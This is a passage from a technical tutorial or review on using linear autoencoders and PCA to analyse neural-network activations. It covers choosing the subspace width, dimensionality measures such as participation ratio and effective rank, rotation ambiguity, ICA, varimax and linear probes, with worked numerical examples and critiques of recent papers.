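where Ĉ is the estimate, Θ is the largest angle between the estimated subspace and the true one, and ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any vector.

If this error is 0.6 in the running example, the bound on the sine is 0.24 for k = 1, so the angle is at most 14 degrees. For k = 2 the gap is smaller and the angle can reach 24 degrees. If x₃ had variance 3.8, the bound for k = 2 would be 6, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1. Replacing x₂ with x₃ would then raise the loss by only 0.2, so when the two variances are this close, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the right subspace.

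When no two variances are equal, each optimal subspace contains all the narrower ones. For example, the x₁ axis lies in the plane of x₁ and x₂. The learned columns may not nest, because training at each width can end in a different rotation of the code. For k = 2 the columns might be (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. Deleting the second leaves a direction with variance 6.5 and a loss of 7.5, while an autoencoder trained with k = 1 reaches a loss of 5. So we can't compare widths by training one wide autoencoder and deleting columns.

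*Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) changes the training so that deletion works. Each step draws a random cutoff and sets all later entries of the code to zero, so the first few entries must reconstruct the input well without the others. If the cutoffs 1 and 2 are equally likely, the expected loss in the example is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for columns along x₁ and x₂, and (7.5 + 1)/2 = 4.25 for the rotated columns. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) replaces the random cutoff with an average over all cutoffs, but reports that this version fails to find the optimum efficiently when k is large. For a linear autoencoder, it is usually simpler to compute the eigenvectors of C once and truncate the list.

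### Reading a width off the eigenvalues

The most common rule is a variance threshold, which sets k to the smallest value that retains a given share of the variance. In the running example, a 90% threshold gives k = 2. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) applies such a rule to transformer activations, with 98% as one threshold, and describes the result as the number of effective dimensions "used by the model". This overstates the result, because the threshold measures how many directions are needed to reproduce the activations, and the two selected directions in the running example have no influence on the output.

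The rule can also give a k that is too small to describe the activations well. Some language models produce *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these concentrate 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten models. The share exceeds 95% in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models, so a 95% threshold returns k = 1 for them. This discards all the remaining directions, which carry whatever distinguishes ordinary tokens from each other.

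Leaving out the first token position sometimes solves this. It lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7%. It is safer to project out the dominant direction and apply the threshold to what is left. A sparse autoencoder that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

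Thresholds can also mislead when researchers compare layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) used PCA, alongside a nonlinear autoencoder, and found that fewer components explain the same share of variance in later layers of a language model. Growth in the variance of one component could produce this trend even if the rest of the activation distribution kept its shape.

Another approach is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order and set k at the elbow, where a steep fall gives way to a flat tail. A sharper elbow means that a group of strong directions stands out more clearly from the rest. Choosing k this way helps because a large gap between λₖ and λₖ₊₁ makes the subspace stable. But the running example has no clear elbow, and a massive activation produces a very sharp one at k = 1.

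*Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data* (Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for nonlinear autoencoders. Researchers train a series of them with different widths and look for a sudden drop in the error, but the drop becomes less sharp as the data become more complex. Linear autoencoders don't need such a series, because increasing the width from k − 1 to k lowers the error by exactly λₖ. However, linear methods tend to overestimate the dimension of curved data, such as the circle of weekdays, which is one-dimensional but needs k = 2.

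Their own method starts with a code that is deliberately too wide. It adds several linear layers between the encoder and decoder, trains with weight decay, and counts the directions that the code still uses. On five-dimensional noise embedded in 20 dimensions, the singular values of the code's covariance fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ after the fifth, while an ordinary autoencoder used its whole code. A tied linear autoencoder needs only the weight decay. With k = 3 and a penalty strength of γ = 2, the running example keeps the two directions whose variance exceeds γ. The researcher still has to choose γ instead of k.

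### Participation ratio and effective rank

Two other measures summarise all the eigenvalues in one number. The *participation ratio* is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals D if D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it never exceeds the rank. For the running example, with eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1, it is 14²/(81 + 16 + 1) = 2.0. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) recommends it for cases where a subspace formally has ten dimensions but two of them carry most of the signal.

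The entropy-based *effective rank* is exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ is each eigenvalue's share of the total. It also equals D for D equal eigenvalues, but it gives weak directions more weight. Some researchers compute the shares from singular values instead, which gives weak directions even more weight because singular values are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances.

The choice hardly matters for the running example, but it can matter enormously for spectra with a long tail. Suppose one direction has half of the variance and a thousand others share the other half equally:

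| Measure | Running example | One strong direction, 1,000 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank from variances | 2.3 | 63 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 2.7 | 928 |

All three describe how evenly the variance is spread, and none is a recommended cutoff. With k = 4, an autoencoder for the second spectrum would retain just over half the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found that 70–80% of the variance is typically retained when k equals the participation ratio.

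Small samples make the participation ratio too low. Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true,

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of neurons sampled from a larger population. Someone who records every neuron in a layer can ignore the second term. If the true value is 100, then 100 inputs give an estimate of about 50, while 10,000 inputs give 99. The bias arises because the usual formula multiplies some activations by themselves, and the corrected estimator averages only over products of different inputs and neurons. The approximation assumes activation vectors of roughly equal length, so it doesn't apply to layers with massive activations.

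Noise has the opposite effect. Adding noise of variance 1 to every direction in the running example changes the eigenvalues to 10, 5 and 2 and raises the participation ratio to 2.2. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's activations over many contexts, and the variance behind the noise in those averages differed by a factor of seven hundred between the training runs it compares. A difference in measured dimension could therefore have come from the noise. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and uses the covariance between the halves, where independent noise averages out.

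### Held-out data and the network's performance

Reconstruction error on held-out activations can't be used to decide where to stop increasing k, because it never rises with k. The subspaces are nested, so projecting an activation onto a larger one never moves it further from its reconstruction. Held-out error can still reveal overfitting: if it is much higher than the error on the training set, the subspace has overfit that set.

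*Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) addresses this with *bi-cross-validation*, which holds out some rows and some columns of the data matrix at the same time (for activations, some inputs and some neurons). The method fits a rank-k model to the part of the matrix outside those rows and columns, and uses it to predict the block where they meet. With this method, an unneeded component can increase the error because it adds noise to the prediction. If the data are pure noise, for example, a rank-1 model has a higher expected error than a model with no components.

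*Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) shows that bi-cross-validation has trouble when the held-out rows contain most of a component. Massive activations are likely to cause this problem because a few tokens can carry almost the entire first component.

Neither kind of error involves the rest of the network. To include it, a researcher can replace each activation with its projection onto the first k principal directions, run the remaining layers, and plot performance against k. A common score is the fraction of loss recovered,

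(L₀ − Lₖ) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the network's normal loss, L₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero, and Lₖ is the loss with the projection. The score depends heavily on how much harm zeroing does. If it raises the loss from 2 to 10, recovering 99% still leaves the loss 0.08 too high.

Such a sweep adds directions in order of variance, which may not be their order of importance. In the running example, performance stays at its worst for k = 1 and k = 2 and recovers completely at k = 3. The sweep therefore suggests that the network needs three dimensions, although it needs only x₃. Someone who stopped at k = 2 might conclude that the layer had no effect. Methods that train the subspace on the network's output can find x₃ with k = 1.

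A case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) shows something similar in a language model. Removing the first principal component at one layer changed the response format to a direct answer. Removing the first three made the model write a rationale for each option, while components four to ten had little influence. A few examples can't establish what each component does, but they suggest that a component's influence doesn't decline smoothly with its variance.

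### Attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions

The largest set of measurements here comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million activation vectors of each type from GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and ran further tests on Pythia models and Qwen3-4B. They centred the activations and computed a singular value decomposition, which gives the same subspaces as training a tied autoencoder.

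Attention outputs, the vectors that attention layers add to the residual stream, had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 entries, the effective rank was 2,506 for attention outputs and 3,611 for the residual stream. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave almost identical values for the attention output, so sample size is not a concern in this case.

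The difference was even larger in performance sweeps, where the top 39.1% of directions were enough to recover over 99% of the loss for attention outputs, while MLP outputs needed 95.3% of directions and the residual stream needed 96.9%.

The contrast between attention and MLP outputs held in every middle layer tested, but the residual stream was less consistent:

| Model and text | Dimensions | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
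|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 768 | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 4,096 | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. For Qwen3-8B, the effective rank is more than a third lower on code than on Chinese text, so these numbers depend on the dataset as well as the model.

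These results seem to conflict with those of Delisle and Tan, who found 97% of the variance along one direction in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference is probably because Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, and calculated effective rank from singular values, which gives weak directions the most weight. Their 90% figure is best read as describing ordinary tokens.

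One paper attributes the low rank of attention outputs partly to the matrix that combines the attention heads. Each head writes to its own subspace, and together the heads have just enough dimensions to span the residual stream, so if any of their subspaces overlap, they cannot span all of it. The combining matrix also weakens some directions in which the heads' outputs vary, which accounts for most of the decline at the low end of the spectrum.

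The finding has a practical consequence for sparse autoencoders, which often contain *dead features* that never activate. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time, on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between 55% and 76% of the features were dead for attention outputs, compared with at most 8% for the residual stream. This may be because randomly initialised features often point along directions in which the activations barely vary.

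One remedy tested for dead features was to project the initial decoder weights onto the top 768 singular directions and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. In an autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time, this reduced the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4 and slightly improved reconstruction. Projecting onto a random subspace instead made training worse. With a million features, the projection alone still left many dead, but combining it with an optimiser that updates only active features reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

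Effective rank doesn't fully explain dead features. With 32 active features, 46% were dead in the residual stream at layer 15 but only 7% at layer 7, although the effective ranks were almost the same. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open. Effective rank also didn't give the right width for the remedy. Widths from 256 to 2,048 dimensions worked well, all below 2,506.

### Dimensions that influence the output

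All the measures based on C count directions in which activations vary. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) instead counts directions that affect the output. It uses the *Jacobian* J, the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. If Jv = 0, a small change along v has no effect on the output. The paper averages JᵀJ over many inputs and defines the *causal dimensionality* κ as the entropy-based effective rank of this average.

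In the running example, suppose the output is 2x₃. Then J = (0, 0, 2), and JᵀJ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so κ = 1. The participation ratio of C is 2, but J maps the two directions that dominate C to zero.

Calculating κ exactly for a large model would take thousands of backward passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimate it from sparse autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. They use each feature's activation and a gradient to approximate its effect on the output, then count the features that score above a fixed threshold. As the autoencoders grew from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, the number that fired regularly grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427.

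Sarkar and Deka then fit a curve that levels off as the autoencoder grows and take its ceiling as the estimate of κ. The result is about 1,990, or 86% of the available dimensions, with a 95% interval of 545 to 5,130. The upper end is impossible, because κ cannot exceed 2,304. They call 1,990 an order-of-magnitude figure but consider the ratio of 0.86 robust, since another type of curve gives 0.77. However, the ratio is the estimate divided by a constant, so it is just as uncertain, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.2. The fit also uses only four points, and the last doubling of the autoencoder's size nearly doubled the count, from 763 to 1,427, whereas we would expect growth to slow near a ceiling.

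Some of the headline results follow from the calibration alone. The threshold selects the top 2% of an autoencoder's 16,384 features, which is always about 328. Sarkar and Deka get 328 again when they recalibrate it for Gemma-2-9B, and also at all eight layers they tested in the smaller model. They acknowledge this, but still describe κ in the abstract as "invariant to model scaling". The better evidence is that applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one selects 336 features. This shows that the scores are similarly distributed in the two models, but not that the models use equally many dimensions.

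The slower growth of the influential features doesn't follow from the calibration, because the threshold stays fixed as the autoencoders grow. But it does depend on the threshold's value. Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but it did for only three. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of influential features grew 21-fold, faster than the number of features that fired. An appendix reports 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth reported at 0.3 times the original.

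Counting features also doesn't give the number of dimensions, since many features can point in similar directions. In an earlier series of autoencoders, which let more features fire as the width increased, 28,801 features passed the threshold in a space of 2,304 dimensions. On synthetic data with 50 known causal directions, the researchers' autoencoders recovered none of them in any of 24 runs. The definition of κ is useful, but this method doesn't yet measure it reliably.

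Even an exact value of κ would not by itself give the number of dimensions the network uses, because the Jacobian measures how the output would respond to a change, whether or not such changes occur. A direction makes a difference on real inputs only if the activations vary along it and it influences the output. If the running example had a fourth coordinate that strongly influenced the output but was always zero, that coordinate would count towards κ but contribute nothing to C.

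The bottleneck width needed depends partly on the task. A model may use most of its dimensions across general text but only a few for a particular calculation such as addition. The width needed to reconstruct activations from a broad dataset can therefore be far larger than the width needed to study a single behaviour.

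## From a subspace to single directions

The reconstruction loss determines which subspace a tied linear autoencoder finds, but not the directions of the columns of W within it. Linking a concept to a single entry of the code requires a further assumption about the concept, such as that it has a larger variance than other concepts or is independent of them.

### Why the columns mix concepts

Replacing W with WQ, where Q is any k×k orthogonal matrix, changes the code from z to Qᵀz but doesn't change the reconstruction, because QQᵀ = I.

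Suppose the network in the running example processes customer reviews. The coordinate x₁ is 3 for formal reviews and −3 for informal ones, while x₂ is 2 for praise and −2 for complaints. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 4, as before. With k = 2, an autoencoder whose columns lie along x₁ and x₂ has one unit (one entry of the code) for each concept. Rotating the columns by 45 degrees gives (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, and the codes change as follows:

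| Review | Code before rotation | Code after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal praise | (3, 2) | (3.5, −0.7) |
| Formal complaint | (3, −2) | (0.7, −3.5) |
| Informal praise | (−3, 2) | (−0.7, 3.5) |
| Informal complaint | (−3, −2) | (−3.5, 0.7) |

The first rotated unit is highest on formal praise and the second on informal praise. A researcher who labelled the units by their highest-scoring inputs would miss that the network represents formality and praise separately. Increasing the first unit and decoding the result would change both formality and praise.

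Training doesn't favour the solution whose columns line up with the concepts. The gradient at WQ is the gradient at W multiplied by Q, so rotating the starting weights rotates the solution that plain gradient descent reaches in the same way. When the initial weights are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, every rotation is equally likely. For k = 2, the columns then have a one in nine chance of ending within 5 degrees of the two concepts.

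Kanavati and colleagues consider rotation the worst of the ambiguities in a linear code. Unlike a change of sign or order, which leaves each concept in its own unit, rotation mixes concepts across units and makes the units hard to reproduce from one training run to the next. Comparisons between two runs should therefore use WWᵀ, which is the same for both if they found the same subspace.

### Diagonalising the covariance of the code

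The simplest remedy is to compute the covariance matrix of the code, WᵀCW, and find its eigenvectors. If these are the columns of a matrix V, then the columns of WV are the principal components. For the rotated autoencoder above,

WᵀCW = [6.5 −2.5; −2.5 6.5].

Its eigenvalues are 9, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, and 4, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2. Multiplying W by the first eigenvector gives (1, 0, 0), and multiplying it by the second gives (0, 1, 0), so the units for formality and praise are separate again.

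This works because W = UQ at the optimum, where the columns of U are the k leading eigenvectors of C. The covariance of the code is then QᵀΛQ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the k largest eigenvalues, so diagonalising the covariance recovers Q up to signs. This takes little compute even if the activations have thousands of entries, because the covariance matrix is only k×k.

Principal components match concepts only if the concepts lie along perpendicular directions, are uncorrelated in the data and have different variances. If x₂ were 3 for praise and −3 for complaints, both variances would be 9 and the covariance of the code would be 9I for every rotation, so diagonalising it would not single out the concept directions.

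Correlation is probably the more common problem. Suppose formal reviews in the dataset are more often favourable, so that the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is then 3, and the first principal component lies 25 degrees away from formality. The network has not changed, so the component has moved only because the researcher chose different reviews.

A direction's variance is also a poor guide to how much it matters for a task. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained classifiers on the leading components of each block of a residual network. In the latter half of the network, the leading components needed for 90% of the classification accuracy held only 20–40% of the variance, so most of the variance lay in directions that the classifiers hardly needed. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic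 Interpretability* (2025), PCA is no longer among the predominant methods for decomposing language models.

### Singular vectors of the weights

It would be convenient to recover the principal components from W without going back to the activations. For untied autoencoders, Plaut proposed doing this by taking the left singular vectors of the decoder. These are the columns of U in the decoder's singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal.

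Plaut tested this on the earlier autoencoder, which compresses handwritten digits to 16 numbers. The decoder's columns looked nothing like the principal components, but its singular vectors approximately equaled them, except that seven had the opposite sign. A second test compressed bird images from 196,608 numbers to 36. That dataset was too large for a direct comparison with standard PCA, but the covariance matrix of the new code was approximately diagonal, as expected for principal components.

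The first version of the paper presented the result as a theorem. The third version calls it a "hypothesis" and notes that the attempted proof was wrong, but its conclusion still recommends the method without conditions.

As stated, the hypothesis is false. An untied autoencoder in the running example reaches the minimum loss with the decoder

D = [1 −1; 0 1; 0 0]

and a matching encoder, but the first left singular vector of D lies 32 degrees from x₁. The experiments worked because of weight decay, which Plaut mentions only as beneficial for training. Kunin and colleagues noticed it in the code and proved that the singular vectors are the principal components when the penalty applies to both matrices. Plaut retracted the theorem after they wrote to him.

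For a tied autoencoder without weight decay, the method fails for a different reason. The columns of W are orthonormal at the optimum, so all k singular values are 1. Any orthonormal basis of the subspace can then serve as the left singular vectors, including the mixed columns of W.

Weight decay shrinks the directions by different amounts, which separates the singular values. With strength γ, the singular value for a direction with variance λ is √(1 − γ/λ). For γ = 0.5, this gives 0.972 for x₁ and 0.935 for x₂, so the decomposition separates them in the right order. For γ = 0.01, the values differ by only 0.0007, and small errors left over from training could mix the two directions. Without any penalty, the code's covariance WᵀCW has eigenvalues 9 and 4, so diagonalising it is more reliable whenever the activations are available. Both methods return principal components and rely on the same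 assumptions as PCA.

### Breaking the symmetry during training

Another option is to change the loss so that rotating the code affects it. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* gives each unit its own weight-decay strength. Shrinking directions by the same factor adds more reconstruction error for those with larger variance, so the loss is lowest when the direction with the largest variance has the weakest decay. The paper proves that every local minimum then consists of the principal components in order, up to sign, if every decay strength is smaller than the k-th eigenvalue.

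In the running example, let the penalty strengths be 0.5 for the first unit and 1 for the second. The minimum of the penalised loss is 3.72, with x₁ in the first unit and x₂ in the second. The penalties favour this correct order only slightly. Swapping x₁ and x₂ raises the loss by about 0.11, to 3.83, whereas using x₃ in place of x₂ would raise it by 2.25.

Training therefore finds the subspace quickly and then turns very slowly towards the principal components. The paper measures this with the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss at the minimum, which plain gradient descent needs roughly that many steps to overcome. In the notation used here, it is at least

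2(k − 1)(λ₁ − λₖ) · [(λ₂ − λₖ) + ... + (λₖ₋₁ − λₖ)] / (λ₁λₖ),

even with the best choice of penalties. If the k leading eigenvalues are evenly spaced from k down to 1, this bound is about 580 for k = 10 and 950,000 for k = 100. The training loss hardly shows the problem, since almost all of the improvement comes from finding the subspace. A flat loss curve is no evidence that the units have stopped rotating.

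Nested dropout, which trains the first few units to work without the others, also has trouble aligning wide codes. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, both the non-uniform penalties and an averaged form of nested dropout failed to do so within 50,000 passes through the data, even with the Adam optimiser.

The paper's own solution adds a small rotation of the code to each gradient step. It computes the rotation from the off-diagonal entries of the code's covariance matrix, so the rotation stops once the units are uncorrelated. The rotation leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged, and in the experiments it aligned the units much faster than the penalties did with ordinary gradient descent. This is useful for someone who needs ordered components throughout training, but diagonalising the code's covariance once is enough if they are needed only at the end.

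None of these changes help if two concepts have equal variances, because they all look for principal components. *σ-PCA*, the method Kanavati and colleagues propose, uses the shape of the distribution as well. Its loss is the mean of

‖x − WΣh(Σ⁻¹Wᵀx)‖²,

where Σ is a diagonal matrix of the units' standard deviations and h is a nonlinear function, such as a scaled tanh, that acts on each unit separately. If h did nothing, Σ and its inverse would cancel and leave the ordinary tied autoencoder. With a nonlinear h, the loss depends on the rotation.

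Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. The activations lie at the corners of a square. Their variance is 4 in every direction of the plane, but the shape of their distribution depends on the direction. Along either concept, they take two values, 2 and −2. At 45 degrees, they take three, −2.8, 0 and 2.8, with 0 twice as common as each of the others. This second distribution is closer to the bell shape of a Gaussian. Mixing independent quantities generally has this effect, so the directions with the least Gaussian distributions are good candidates for the original concepts.

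Unlike in a tied autoencoder, Kanavati and colleagues also compute the gradient only through the encoder, because the decoder's contribution would otherwise outweigh the encoder's. The method still assumes that the directions are perpendicular, and also that the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian. If two independent concepts are Gaussian with equal variance, the activations form a perfectly round cloud, so no method that uses only the activations can find the concepts' directions.

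### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) also looks for independent, non-Gaussian quantities, but their directions don't have to be perpendicular. It first *whitens* the code by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. It then finds the rotation V that makes the units as non-Gaussian as possible. If the columns of W are the principal components and Σ is the diagonal matrix of their standard deviations, the encoder is VᵀΣ⁻¹Wᵀ and the decoder is WΣV. Their product is still WWᵀ, so the subspace and the reconstructions stay the same.

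After ICA, however, the weights are no longer tied. Each unit has one direction for reading the concept from an activation and a generally different one for writing it back. Distances between codes also no longer match distances between activations.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared PCA with ICA for finding *tuning dimensions* in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Tuning dimensions are properties of the input that account for much of the variance in a group of neurons. They didn't train an autoencoder, but PCA gives the same subspace as a tied linear one.

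They began with 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase (the order of the dark and light stripes), so they knew which properties each method should recover. After fitting each method, they chose points along every component, converted them back to activations and optimised an image to reproduce each activation. They then judged by eye what changed from one image to the next. ICA recovered all three properties, but PCA missed the angle with both three and six components.

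Standard implementations of ICA start by projecting the data onto the leading principal components, so ICA and PCA work in the same subspace when they use the same number of components. The difference in their results must come from the directions they choose within it. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA failed because its components have to be perpendicular. But ICA also differs from PCA in using the shape of the data's distribution, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

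For InceptionV1 itself, they recorded activations at one random position in each of one million images. They listed seven expected tuning dimensions for each of the first two layers, based on an earlier classification of the neurons by hand. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed edge frequency and green/red contrast in the first layer and only green/red contrast in the second.

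The evidence for ICA's advantage is thus a few visual judgments by people who knew which properties they hoped to find. Dey and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and say that no quantitative measure exists for checking the interpretations.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. With a million activations per layer, the standard algorithm converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Dividing every activation by its length, which limits the influence of massive activations, raised this to 8. Accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised it to 10. For the remaining layers, Liu and Han reduced the number of components.

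To test whether people could interpret the components, expert annotators examined 150 of the converged ones, drawn at random. They labelled 127 with high confidence and found 8 unclear. They also tested labels on new sentences. For example, a component labelled "after" had a score of −22.4 in a sentence containing that word and −1.0 in the same sentence with "when" in its place. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show how many principal components people could interpret. However, ICA did better than PCA in all three models on a separate test of how well a few components predict a given concept.

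The most strongly non-Gaussian components often detected single words or short phrases. Components that depended on more of the preceding text tended to be closer to Gaussian, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. ICA's criterion may therefore be weakest for broad properties such as a document's topic or tone.

### Varimax

*Varimax* is an older method that rotates the columns of W until each has a few large entries and many small ones. For every column it takes the squares of the entries and measures how far they are from their average. It then chooses the rotation that maximises

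Σⱼ Σᵢ (wᵢⱼ² − mⱼ)²,

where wᵢⱼ is entry i of column j and mⱼ is the average of the squared entries in that column. For the mixed columns in the running example, the sum is 0.33. For columns along x₁ and x₂ it is 1.33, so varimax returns the two concepts.

Unlike ICA, varimax keeps the columns orthonormal and the weights tied. *Advancing Reacting Flow Simulations with Data-Driven Models* (2022) uses varimax to interpret principal components in combustion research, and notes that the rotated directions retain the same total variance but divide it differently. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) reports that experts in fields such as Earth science often recognise the rotated components as meaningful factors. The paper suggests that this happens when the true W is sparse, since a sufficiently sparse matrix can be recovered uniquely.

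For a neural network, this assumes that a concept involves only a few neurons. That is reasonable for MLP activations, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, the coordinates have no special meaning, so there is little reason to expect a concept to occupy only a few of them. Sparse autoencoders instead assume that few entries of the code are active for any one input.

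### Using labels inside the code

If a researcher can label examples of a concept, the rotation of the code doesn't matter. One method is to average the codes of the inputs with the concept and subtract the average for those without it. Multiplying the difference by W gives a direction in activation space. In the rotated code from the first table, the average is (2.1, −2.1) for formal reviews and (−2.1, 2.1) for informal ones. The difference maps back to (6, 0, 0), which points along formality. Rotating the code also rotates the difference, but multiplying by the rotated W cancels the rotation.

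The other common method is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict the label from the code. Its weight vector p gives the direction Wp. This direction is also independent of the rotation, unless the training treats some axes as special, as a penalty on the absolute values of the probe's weights would.

The two methods can return different directions. Here are the angles between each method's direction and formality's own direction, with principal components for comparison. The probe is a least-squares regression, and the sizes of the two concepts are 3 and 2 throughout.

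| Relation between formality and praise | First principal component | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, perpendicular directions | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Correlation of 0.5, perpendicular directions | 25° | 18° | 0° |
| Independent, directions 45° apart | 12° | 0° | 45° |

When concepts are correlated, the difference of means for formality includes some praise because formal reviews contain more of it. This method therefore requires the labelled groups to be balanced in every other respect. A probe tolerates imbalance because it corrects for the correlation. If the formality and praise directions aren't perpendicular, the probe's direction tilts away from praise, which removes interference when reading formality. This direction is suited to reading formality, but it is no longer the direction in which formality changes the activation.

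Labels can't restore anything that the bottleneck has removed. If the concept lay along x₃, the two groups would have the same average code, and a probe trained on the code would do no better than chance. A second probe trained on the full activations would reveal this by being much more accurate. But the probe trained on the code has k weights to fit instead of d, so it needs fewer labelled examples.

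Labels seem to help in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives in a benchmark of detecting concepts and steering models, and that it generally underperforms simple supervised methods. However, those comparisons used PCA directions themselves, not supervised directions found inside a PCA subspace, which could do considerably better.

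Some concepts have no single direction to find, even with labels. Weekdays, for example, lie on a circle, and a concept may also have different directions in different parts of activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) therefore divides the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into regions, each with its own centre and low-dimensional subspace. It reports that this method outperforms existing unsupervised methods and often supervised ones.

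## Extracting subspaces from activations alone

Tied linear autoencoders and PCA both return the principal subspace of the activations a researcher gives them, so the choice of activations usually matters more than the choice of method.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer, a type of activation (such as the residual stream or the output of one attention head) and the token positions to record.
2. Run the network on a set of texts and record the activations. Set aside whole documents for testing, since tokens from the same document resemble each other.
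3. Compute the mean m of the training activations and subtract it from both sets. If a few massive activations dominate the variance, leave them out or project out their direction.
4. Choose the width k. Compute the covariance matrix C and use its k leading eigenvectors as the columns of W. Alternatively, train W on the reconstruction loss and then replace its columns with an orthonormal basis for their span.
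5. Measure the reconstruction loss on the held-out documents.
6. Fit the subspace again on each half of the training documents and compare the two projections, P₁ and P₂.
7. Store W together with m, because new activations need the same centring.

A convenient measure for step 6 is tr(P₁P₂)/k. It is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For unrelated subspaces it averages k/d, which is 0.016 for 64 dimensions out of 4,096. A low value alongside a good held-out loss suggests that the variances on either side of the cutoff are nearly equal.

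The token positions in step 1 depend on the research question. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) examines how language models pick up a relation from about a dozen examples in the prompt. It records the residual stream only at the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer. Including every token would add variance from the words in the examples.

### Eigendecomposition or gradient training

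The eigendecomposition is the better default. For activations with 4,096 entries, C has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 MB. A program can add up the products xxᵀ batch by batch and delete the activations as it goes, so a long stream of data is not reason enough to use gradient training. Adding up the products for ten million activations takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, several hundred times fewer than an eight-billion-parameter model needs to process the same tokens.

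Gradient training becomes useful when C no longer fits in memory. For Plaut's bird images, with 196,608 numbers each, C would take up 155 GB, while a matrix W with 36 columns takes up 28 MB. (If there are only a few thousand activations, the matrix of their dot products is small and yields the same directions.)

A tied-weight linear autoencoder also helps when the activations change during data collection, for instance when the network is still training. A covariance matrix summed over all batches mixes old and new activations. Oja's subspace rule and Yang's algorithm update the weight matrix W after each batch, so they can track a changing subspace.

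The other good reason is an additional loss term. With a sparsity penalty on the code or a behavioural loss, the problem generally can't be solved by eigendecomposition. One exception is *contrastive PCA*, which looks for directions that vary more in one dataset than in another. If C₀ is the covariance matrix of the second dataset, the best k directions are the k leading eigenvectors of C − C₀.

### The choice of data

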